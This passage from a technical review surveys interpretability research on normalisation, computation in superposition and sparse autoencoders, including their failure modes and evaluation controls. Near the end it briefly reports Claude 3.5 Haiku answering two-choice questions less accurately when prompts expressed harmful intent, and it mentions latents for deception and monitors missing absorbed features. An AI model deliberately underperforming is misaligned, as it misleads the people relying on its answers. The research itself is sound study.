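Direct measurements of overlap would be more informative, but there are few. Loshchilov and colleagues found that inner products between token embeddings tended to be higher in the standard models than in nGPT. They attribute the difference partly to the varying lengths of the embeddings in the standard models. Longer vectors have larger inner products, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that nGPT has less overlap. Even in nGPT, the embeddings formed clusters instead of spreading evenly over the sphere.

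The two nGPT papers, Franke and colleagues, and the 4-bit paper did not measure how many features the model represents in its middle layers or how much those features overlap. None of them traced circuits in nGPT or trained a sparse autoencoder on it (a second model that rebuilds activation vectors from a few active units in a large dictionary). The claim that nGPT promotes superposition is therefore untested, and optimisation currently seems the likelier reason for its speed. Both could be true, since a network that trains more easily might also learn to represent more features.

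### What normalisation does to interpretability

Normalisation makes the effect of each component depend on all the others. Suppose the final residual stream is (1, 1) and one attention head wrote the second coordinate. If a token's score is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length, the score is about 0.71. Without that head it would be 1, so the head lowers the score even though it writes nothing to the first coordinate.

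Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the scale. They record the number by which the normalisation layer divided the stream and treat it as a constant, which makes the layer linear and lets them split a score into contributions. In the example, this method assigns the head a contribution of zero, but its actual effect is −0.29.

The error can be large in real models. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested direct logit attribution, which uses a frozen scale to estimate how much each component directly contributes to a token's score. They compared the estimates for GPT-2 Small's attention heads with the actual effect of subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream. The average error was 49% of the average effect.

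They then removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing its changing scale with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and training the model briefly after each replacement. On a filtered set of texts, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than in the best version that kept LayerNorm. The attribution error fell to zero, which is guaranteed when the last step is linear. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt, became no more accurate. Its errors probably come mostly from other nonlinearities, such as those in the attention and MLP blocks.

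The scale can also carry information that the model uses. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP block, which have large output weights but affect all token scores about equally. These neurons can make the stream longer, which shrinks the differences between scores and makes the prediction less confident. Freezing the scale would hide this effect. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three of these neurons with their averages, which raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the one without LayerNorm. The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident.

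nGPT adds a complication because it rescales the stream itself after every block. In a standard transformer, the stream is an exact sum of the embedding and everything the blocks have written, so an early contribution stays in it unchanged, even if later ones dilute it. In nGPT, every update multiplies the earlier contributions by a factor that depends on the input. If all later outputs were at right angles to the stream and α were always 0.25, the first block's contribution would shrink to about 8% of its size by the end of a model with 24 layers. Someone who wants to trace it has to freeze dozens of scales instead of one.

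The step sizes in α also differ between coordinates, so rotating the stream would change nGPT's behaviour, and the stream's coordinates are no longer arbitrary. This would be easy to avoid by replacing each list of step sizes with a single learned number, which raised the loss by only 0.22% when Loshchilov and colleagues tried it.

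## Can a network compute with features in superposition?

A network has to compute new features as well as store existing ones. A layer may store "in French" and "about law" in overlapping directions, but the network still has to combine them to compute the feature "French legal text". No weighted sum can do this exactly, because it would have to be 0 when either feature is on alone and 1 when both are on. The combination requires a nonlinearity, and an MLP block has only one per neuron.

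A network computes in superposition if it shares neurons among functions so that it can compute more of them than it could with separate neurons for each. A network with suitable weights can certainly do this. The evidence that training finds such weights is weaker and comes from very small networks.

### Absolute values

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of every input feature. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. Each network has a ReLU on its hidden neurons and another on its outputs. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature that doesn't share neurons needs two, one for each sign.

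One experiment used a network with 40 neurons and 100 features of decreasing importance. Without sharing neurons between features, the network had enough for only 20. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network shared neurons and represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to respond to only one feature, while many others responded strongly to one and weakly to several more.

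Elhage and colleagues also worked out how one network shared a neuron. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2f₁ − ½f₂) and feeds output 1 with weight ½ and output 2 with weight 2. It is meant to handle positive values of f₁ and negative values of f₂:

| Input | Neuron | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| f₂ = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

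The unequal weights concentrate nearly all the interference in output 2, where a second neuron can cancel it. With equal weights, each feature would add a false 1 to the other's output. Suppose the second neuron computes ReLU(f₁) and feeds output 2 with weight −5. When only f₁ is active, with f₁ = 1, output 2 receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero. When only f₂ is active, the second neuron outputs zero and output 2 is still correct. The only remaining error is the ¼ that f₂ adds to output 1.

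The cancellation fails when both features are active. If f₁ = 1 and f₂ = −1, output 2 receives 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1, so the scheme depends on sparsity. Two separate neurons could also handle these cases, so the arrangement saves neurons only if the second neuron is also used for something else. Elhage and colleagues couldn't use the loss to measure how much sharing helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

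### All pairs at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on/off features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 if A and B are both on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

Their layer instead connects each neuron, with weight 1, to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1. A neuron then fires only if at least two of its features are on. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons connected to both.

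For example, if 10,000 neurons each connect to a random tenth of the 1,000 features, about 100 neurons connect to both A and B. Of those 100, about ten also connect to a third feature C, and about one connects to both C and a fourth feature D.

| Features that are on | What the 100 neurons do | Reading of "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| A | none fires | 0 |
| A and B | all output 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 10 output 1 | 0.1 |
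| C and D | 1 outputs 1 | 0.01 |
| A, B and C | 90 output 1, 10 output 2 | 1.1 |

A threshold of 1/2 gives the right answer in every row. With any two features on, the network would almost certainly compute all 499,500 ANDs correctly, using about a fiftieth as many neurons as the obvious method.

The scheme has limits. When A is on and B is off, each additional active feature raises the reading by about 0.1, so a fixed threshold of 1/2 fails once about six features are on. With only 1,000 neurons, a pair of features shares ten neurons on average, but about 20 pairs share none and can't be read at all.

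Hänni and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of active features, a width of order log⁸ d / ε² is enough to read every AND to within ε, where d is the total number of features. This width grows very slowly with d, but it is enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million features, if the logarithm has base 2. With ε = 0.1 and a constant of 1, the formula would require 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one neuron for each pair of features. The bound is probably very conservative, since the example above needed only 10,000 neurons for 1,000 features.

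If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer has to read them first, which adds interference. The width then grows like √d, apart from logarithmic factors.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the computing layers with error-correction layers, which push each value back towards 0 or 1. If real networks do something similar, small changes to their activations should have little effect. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 Small that found this, but they call it weak evidence.

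### Computing a chosen list

The all-pairs task is unusual because it covers every pair of features. A real layer has to compute particular combinations and pass on the results in compressed form. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how many neurons this takes. In its version of the task, the network must compute any chosen list of d′ ANDs, in a given order, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

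Storing d′ on/off features takes a width of only about log d′ if the number of active features is fixed. Computing the list takes at least about √(d′ log d′) neurons, and Adler and Shavit construct a network that needs about √d′ log d′. The lower bound comes from counting, here for a million ANDs:

1. A million ANDs can come in 1,000,000! different orders, and each order is a different task.
2. The same architecture has to handle every order, so its weights must specify which one it is computing. This takes about 18.5 million bits.
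3. A network with a fixed number of m × m weight matrices, and a fixed number of bits per weight, has room for a number of bits proportional to m². With a single matrix of 8-bit weights, m must be at least about 1,500.

A network of width m can therefore compute at most about m²/log m such features. This is far more than one per neuron, but far fewer than the exponential number it can store.

Adler and Shavit mostly assign a random set of neurons to each *output* and send both of its inputs there, whereas Hänni and colleagues assign a random set to each *input* and compute each AND in the neurons that its two inputs share. Adler and Shavit's method works best when each input takes part in few ANDs, so they treat heavily used inputs separately. The results are exact, so layers can be stacked without accumulating errors. However, the basic version allows only two active inputs. Allowing k of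 them multiplies the width by about k · 2ᵏ · log d, which for k = 10 is more than 10,000 even before the logarithm.

The two papers are compatible because they count different weights. All pairs of d features make about d²/2 ANDs, so Adler and Shavit's lower bound would require a width at least proportional to d, while Hänni and colleagues need only about √d. The neurons in the all-pairs layer do the same thing whatever list of ANDs one wants. The readout selects and orders the ANDs, using separate weights for each one, or about 5 billion weights in the example above if we count the zeros. Hänni and colleagues don't count these weights as part of the layer, whereas Adler and Shavit count the weights that produce the outputs because the outputs have to fit back into m neurons.

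Their lower bound also assumes a fixed depth and precision, and it applies to an architecture that must handle every list. A network that computes one convenient set of functions can be smaller. Approximation doesn't explain the difference between the two results because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a threshold makes any reading of an on/off feature exact if its error is below 1/2.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

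To see whether training finds weights like those in these constructions, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute ReLU functions of 100 sparse features. The network embedded the features as random directions in a residual stream of width 1,000 and had to output f + ReLU(f) for each feature f. The trained network had a lower error than the obvious solution without sharing neurons, which gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the rest, for an average squared error of 0.0833 per active feature.

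Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the advantage. The 100 embedding directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual stream mixes the features a little. Sending f through the stream and reading it back gives f − Mf, where the matrix M describes the mixing. To produce the right output, the neurons have to supply ReLU(f) + Mf, so they also have an unintended linear task.

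Bhagat and colleagues then trained a simpler network on ReLU(f) + Mf directly and varied M. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. With random M, the advantage grew with the size of M's entries up to about 0.03 and then shrank. To test whether the mixing had only helped training find a good solution to the ReLU task, they continued training a network that had the advantage, but without mixing. Its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution.

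This is strong evidence that the original advantage didn't come from computing 100 ReLU functions, but it doesn't fully explain what the network does. Shi and colleagues note that the results come from single runs without error bars. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from M, and it reproduced the general pattern but not the full advantage.

### A different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(f). With squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest. When they replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 features about equally well.

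A made-up example shows why the loss can matter so much. Suppose one feature is active with value 1. The obvious solution gets it completely right half the time and completely wrong the other half, so its average total error is 0.5 with either loss. Now suppose a shared code makes the active output 0.2 too low and adds an error of 0.1 to each of the other 99 outputs. Its total squared error is 0.04 + 0.99 = 1.03, about twice as high as the obvious solution's. Its total fourth-power error is 0.0016 + 0.0099 = 0.0115, about 43 times lower than the obvious solution's, because small errors shrink much more when raised to the fourth power than when squared. Every exponent above 2 that the researchers tried, from 2.5 to 8, produced a similarly even spread of errors.

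The code they found is simple:

- **Encoding.** Each feature strongly activates 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, with weights of about 0.34. Its other weights are about −0.02. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features.
- **Readout.** The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which means they roughly undo the encoding. Each output therefore depends mainly on the neurons that encode its feature.
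- **Shrinkage.** The outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. This also shrinks the interference with inactive features.

To check this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature's output was then the largest. They also replaced all the weights with a version that kept the same pattern of connections but had only three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the obvious solution. A random pattern with five neurons per feature, adjusted to reduce overlaps, did just as well, so the particular connections learned in training seem unimportant.

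This is the clearest trained example of computation in superposition so far, and its code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, found a similar code in a small network that had to report which inputs were active, regardless of their values. A Bloom filter is a data structure that marks several positions for each item and later checks whether they are all marked. Gibson's explanation of the trained network is still incomplete.

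It is hard to say how often larger networks would learn such codes. Developers usually train language models with a loss based on the probability of the correct next token, not with squared or fourth-power error. Factors besides the loss also matter, since the absolute-value networks shared neurons under squared error. A likely reason is that their outputs had a ReLU and a bias, which can remove small interference, while the later networks' outputs had neither. Researchers also disagree about whether the MLP neurons of real models could tolerate the noise from sharing.

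### What random weights already make readable

A trained code can also look more impressive than it is, because random codes perform surprisingly well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compares trained and random codes for twice as many features as neurons, and measures how many features can be active at once before a fixed linear threshold can no longer detect every feature reliably. With 200 neurons, networks trained with fourth-power error could handle up to eight active features, untrained random codes up to six, and networks trained with squared error only one.

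Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task with 100 inputs, three of them active, and usually 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 ANDs. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, instead of reading only a sparse subset as in Hänni and colleagues. The weights were typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no visible pattern. Every neuron contributed to every AND, even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own. By Newgas's approximate calculation, this dense solution has lower error than the sparse one when few inputs are active. With ten or more active, training tended to find cruder solutions.

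To read "A and B" from Newgas's networks, one adds the neurons whose weights for A and B have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. Hänni and colleagues prove that the same rule works in a layer with random weights that nobody has trained. It is easiest to follow if every weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, there is no bias, and no other features are active:

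| Features that are on | Average of same-sign neurons | Average of opposite-sign neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of them | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When both features are on, half of the same-sign neurons receive +2 and the other half receive −2, which the ReLU sets to zero. The two inputs cancel in the opposite-sign neurons. The difference is therefore exactly the AND. Other active features add noise and change the scale, but with suitable rescaling the error shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the layer's width.

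A wide enough layer therefore makes every AND readable, including those the network doesn't use. A probe, which is a linear readout trained to test whether a model represents something, can therefore succeed on an AND that plays no role in the network's computation. Hänni and colleagues suggest this could explain why Samuel Marks found that probes on language models can read the exclusive or (XOR) of seemingly arbitrary pairs of features. XOR means that exactly one of the two features is on. It equals A + B − 2(A and B), so a probe can read it whenever A, B and their AND are readable.

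A successful probe is therefore only weak evidence that a model uses what the probe reads, even if the probe explains 80% of the variance. Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did when they moved one feature's activations to another feature's neurons.

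## How well can sparse autoencoders recover the features?

A probe can only test for a property that someone has thought of. To list a model's features, researchers need a method that finds feature directions on its own. Superposition rules out the simplest such methods. Principal component analysis, for example, finds at most m directions in a layer of width m, which is too few if the layer has more features than dimensions. Dictionary learning looks for a larger set of directions, called a dictionary. Like compressed sensing, it relies on sparsity to choose among the many ways such a set could represent the data.

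Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for recovering features. They have found millions of directions in large language models, many with meanings that people can recognise. But on artificial data with known features, SAEs often miss most of the features, and common quality scores don't detect this failure.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activation vectors from one place in a model, often for about 500 million tokens. It has four parts:

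1. **Encoder.** Each of n units takes a weighted sum of the activation vector h and applies a ReLU: zᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ·h + bᵢ). There are usually at least 16 times as many units as dimensions.
2. **Sparsity rule.** A penalty or a fixed limit keeps most units at zero on any one input.
3. **Decoder.** Each unit has a vector vᵢ, and the SAE rebuilds the activation as ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + … + z_n v_n.
4. **Loss.** In the original design, training minimises the average of |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ|vᵢ|, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

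Researchers call the units latents. The vector vᵢ is an estimate of a feature direction, and zᵢ is an estimate of the feature's value. The penalty includes the length |vᵢ| because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the values small and the vectors long.

Sparse autoencoders limit the encoder to computations that a layer of neurons could perform, because the model itself may be unable to use features that only sparse optimisation can recover.

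A person or a language model labels a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most and writing a description. A second language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active. The accuracy of these predictions is the latent's automated interpretability score.

### What the variants repair

The original penalty makes every value too small. Suppose the activation is a single feature direction of length 1, and a latent has exactly the right vector. Its value z then minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2 instead of 1. Later designs fix this and other faults:

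| Variant | What it changes | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and penalises only the first decision | values too small |
| JumpReLU | gives each latent a learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents | values too small |
| TopK | keeps only the k largest latents | sparsity hard to control |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest latents across a batch of inputs | same number of latents for simple and complex inputs |
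| End-to-end | trains the SAE to preserve the model's output | latents spent on variation that hardly affects the output |
| Matryoshka | makes small parts of the dictionary work on their own | general latents that split or develop gaps |

Researchers still have to choose how many latents should be active. If the number is too low, latents tend to mix correlated features, and if it is too high, they form other unhelpful mixtures. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) set the number separately for each input, based on the length of its activation vector. Their SAE reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and did not require tuning k.

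### Thirty-four million latents

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code.

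About 65% of the latents in this dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live ones. The share was 35% in a dictionary of 4 million latents and only 2% in one of a million. Latents die because a ReLU passes back no training signal when its output is zero, so a latent that is inactive on every input stops learning. (A few "dead" latents may simply represent things that come up less than once in 10 million tokens.)

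Better training can prevent most dead latents. Shi and colleagues describe TopK dictionaries in which up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. When the researchers trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, only 7% died in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4.

Even 12 million live latents don't imply 12 million features, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. Several latents may cover one feature, one latent may mix several features, and many features may have no latent. Templeton and colleagues expected a complete list of features to be orders of magnitude larger than their dictionaries.

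### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one splits it into separate latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Each is easy to describe, but the larger dictionary has no general punctuation latent, even though the model may use the general concept. This feature splitting happens because a single "comma" latent whose vector includes the punctuation direction can replace separate punctuation and comma latents, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

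Splitting can occur even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues used data drawn from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

Lee and colleagues found that published dictionaries often contain directions that overlap more than their number requires. Splitting may also explain this. For example, if the "comma" and "full stop" vectors each combine a shared punctuation part with an equally long part of their own, their overlap is 1/2.

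In feature absorption, the general latent survives but has gaps. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this with latents for a word's first letter. Suppose w₁ is the direction for "starts with S", w₂ is the direction for the word "short", and the two are at right angles with length 1. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both kinds of input perfectly:

| Input | Activation | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
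|---|---|---|---|
| another S-word | w₁ | latent 1 adds w₁ | latent 1 adds w₁ |
| "short" | w₁ + w₂ | latent 1 adds w₁, latent 2 adds w₂ | latent 2 adds w₁ + w₂ |

The faithful dictionary has a penalty of 2λ on "short", while the absorbing one has a penalty of 1.41λ because its single active vector has length √2. Training therefore favours the dictionary in which the S-latent is inactive on "short". The two directions don't overlap, so this fault comes from the training objective and would occur even without superposition.

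The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a latent for that word was active instead. Removing the "short" latent reduced the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter by more than 6 points in the model's raw scores, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. A monitor that relied on the S-latent would have missed this case. None of the SAEs in the study matched a linear probe at identifying first letters.

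In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) reduced absorption by nesting dictionaries inside one another. In their SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Suppose the latent for words starting with S is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. If the S-latent fails to fire on "short", the first group's reconstruction gets worse, because that group doesn't include the "short" latent.

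With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 for BatchTopK to 0.05. The average number of latents needed to identify a first letter fell from three to one. But explained variance also dropped from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

These are large improvements, but the absorption measure covers only first-letter features and depends on manually chosen thresholds. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs on models trained on board games, where researchers know many of the properties the model should represent. Nesting also assumes that general features should come first, which may not match how the model organises them.

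An SAE with too few latents can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, so making the dictionary smaller isn't a safe way to avoid splitting and absorption.

### Different runs, different latents

If an SAE finds a model's true features, training it again from different random starting values should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than those with the original penalty.

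Agreement between runs can be much higher. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with 3,072 latents in which 94% of the latents in one run matched a latent in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Training to preserve only the model's output gives less stable latents, and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across runs. High agreement can also be misleading. One design appeared very stable because every run began from the same dictionary, and its advantage disappeared when the runs started independently.

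The latents that change between runs may matter less than you would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run. Stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable latents each had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

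Different runs placed the unstable latents in similar low-dimensional subspaces, so these latents were not just noise. For instance, two runs might learn the same plane but different pairs of directions within it. The plane would then be reproducible, but a description of one of the directions might apply only to the run that produced it.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Larger SAE dictionaries leave less of the variance unexplained, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708/n^0.317, where n is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The fitted share never falls below 18.6%, but that floor is an extrapolation, and a different method might avoid it.

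Some of an SAE's reconstruction error probably consists of rare features that the SAE hasn't learned. Some may consist of dense features, which are active on most inputs and so don't suit a sparse dictionary. Engels and colleagues could predict part of the error from the activation vector with a linear map, so it isn't pure noise. Large dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

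Unexplained variance poorly measures how much of the model's behaviour an SAE has missed. In one layer, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents around a direction with high variance, while a version trained partly on the model's output used two. Changing that direction hardly affected the model's output, except at the first token.

A part of a vector that contains little of its variance can also strongly affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that separated concept vectors into two parts. One part, which combined directions with a strong influence on the model's words, contained 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Replacing the other part did so in 5% of trials.

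### Good reconstructions from wrong directions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

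When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features, and BatchTopK found just three. When some features were much more common than others, as seems likely in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

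Wrong directions can work this well because a large dictionary contains a direction that partly matches almost any vector. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with the vector, which explains 12% of its squared length. The best match for the remainder explains a similar share of what is left. Picking 20 directions this way would explain well over half of the vector's squared length, even if none of them were related to how the data arose.

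*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some occur only when a more general feature is active. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because a real model probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent as a detector of its closest feature, using F1, which is 1 only if the detector has no false alarms and no misses. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.97. The probes had the advantage of labelled examples, but their score shows that the information was available. Every feature in this test is a single direction, so unusual feature shapes can't explain the SAEs' lower scores.

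SAEs with a stronger encoder, which selected latents one at a time to best match the part of the input not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstructions but worse latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. The SAEs were using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

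Mathematical guarantees of recovery depend on assumptions about the data that nobody has verified for language models. One analysis of the SAE objective found that even its best solution recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse.

### Controls with random directions and random models

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether common quality scores depend on what an SAE learns. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three constrained versions. One had fixed random decoder vectors, and another had fixed random encoder weights. In the third, the decoder vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

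The constrained SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. When a single latent had to detect a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. On a test of editing facts, such as changing a city's country without changing its language, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

The closest matches came mostly from the third version, which still leaves the vectors room to learn. A vector that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas unrelated directions in this model typically overlap by only 0.02. With fixed decoder vectors, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and BatchTopK's editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. In a harder test, Makelov and colleagues tried changing a few latents to control how GPT-2 identifies the person a sentence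 refers to, and found that fixed random directions did much worse than learned ones. So the SAEs do learn something, but several popular scores barely reflect it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, SAEs scored about as well on a model with random weights as on the trained one, especially for the larger models.

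A random network still passes on information about which word it has read, so a latent for a single word can accurately describe such a network. In later layers, latents from trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those from random models still responded to only one or a few. The scores measure how well a description fits, so a high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything interesting.

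The difference between trained and random models is clearer in board games. For a model trained to predict chess moves, SAE latents reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model. Linear probes scored 0.98.

Benchmark scores can mislead even when the correct answers are known. Shi and colleagues describe an audit that ran a standard test on a perfect dictionary, with true directions and exact values for a quarter of the features. The dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a score for removing misleading cues. The auditors advised against using this score and a related one, both of which had favoured Matryoshka SAEs.

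### Circles and curves

An SAE describes each activation as a sum of single directions, but some concepts seem to occupy several dimensions. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of the activation in the circle's plane had most of the effect of replacing the layer's entire activation.

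A circle alone is weaker evidence. GPT-2 Small represents the weekdays in a clear circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions about them correctly. Prieto and colleagues showed in their networks that features can also form a circle when they tend to occur with their neighbours in a cycle.

An SAE can represent a circle of radius 1 in two ways. It can use four latents pointing up, down, left and right, with up to two active at once. This reconstructs the circle exactly, and the activations add up to 1.27 on average. Or it can place many latents around the circle and activate only the nearest one, with a value of about 1. Eight latents leave 5% of the variance unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3%. The second method has a lower sparsity penalty, and its error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so one circular concept can take up any number of latents.

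In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026) tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that real SAEs do a mixture of both, which they call dilution. The SAEs spread each curved concept over many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupied. When the concept was the year, some latents responded to particular decades and others to the last digit.

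Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that had to count characters. The model represents the count as a position along a curve, and each latent covers only part of that curve. Someone who reads the latents one by one would see detectors for different ranges of the count and could miss that they together represent a single quantity.

It may be possible to regroup latents that each capture part of the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by how often they were active together, and this separated colours, days and temperatures, which comparing the latents' directions had failed to do.

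### Where the latents have been useful

Even critics of SAEs often see a use for them. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a practical way to decompose activations instead of a list of the features a model uses. Bussmann and colleagues argue that their success against absorption shows that other faults may be easier to fix than people thought.

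If someone already knows which concept to look for, a supervised method is usually better than an SAE. In the comparisons that Shi and colleagues review, probes and similar methods detected named concepts more accurately on average than SAE latents. The main advantage of SAEs is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to test for, but these comparisons don't measure how useful that is.

In the best-controlled success, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which gender predicted the answer perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. A person then read descriptions of the latents that influenced the classifier and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. In Pythia-70M, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off the same number of random latents changed nothing. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose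 from 18% to 50%, and to 93% after the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations. They did not compare this method with removing a supervised gender direction, which might have worked as well.

More recent results are promising but uneven:

- In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% when the prompts also expressed harmful intent. Suppressing a single latent associated with refusal brought accuracy back to 93%. The report did not check thoroughly for side effects.
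- Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used latents to find training examples that might make a model misbehave more broadly. Removing the half of the data closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. This was better than removing examples at random and about as good as asking a language model to choose them.
- Cassano and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs that remove concepts from an image generator. Suppressing latents directly often damaged the pictures. In one system, using the latents only to locate the unwanted concept, and then replacing those parts of the image representation, reduced the share of damaged pictures from 57% to 16%.
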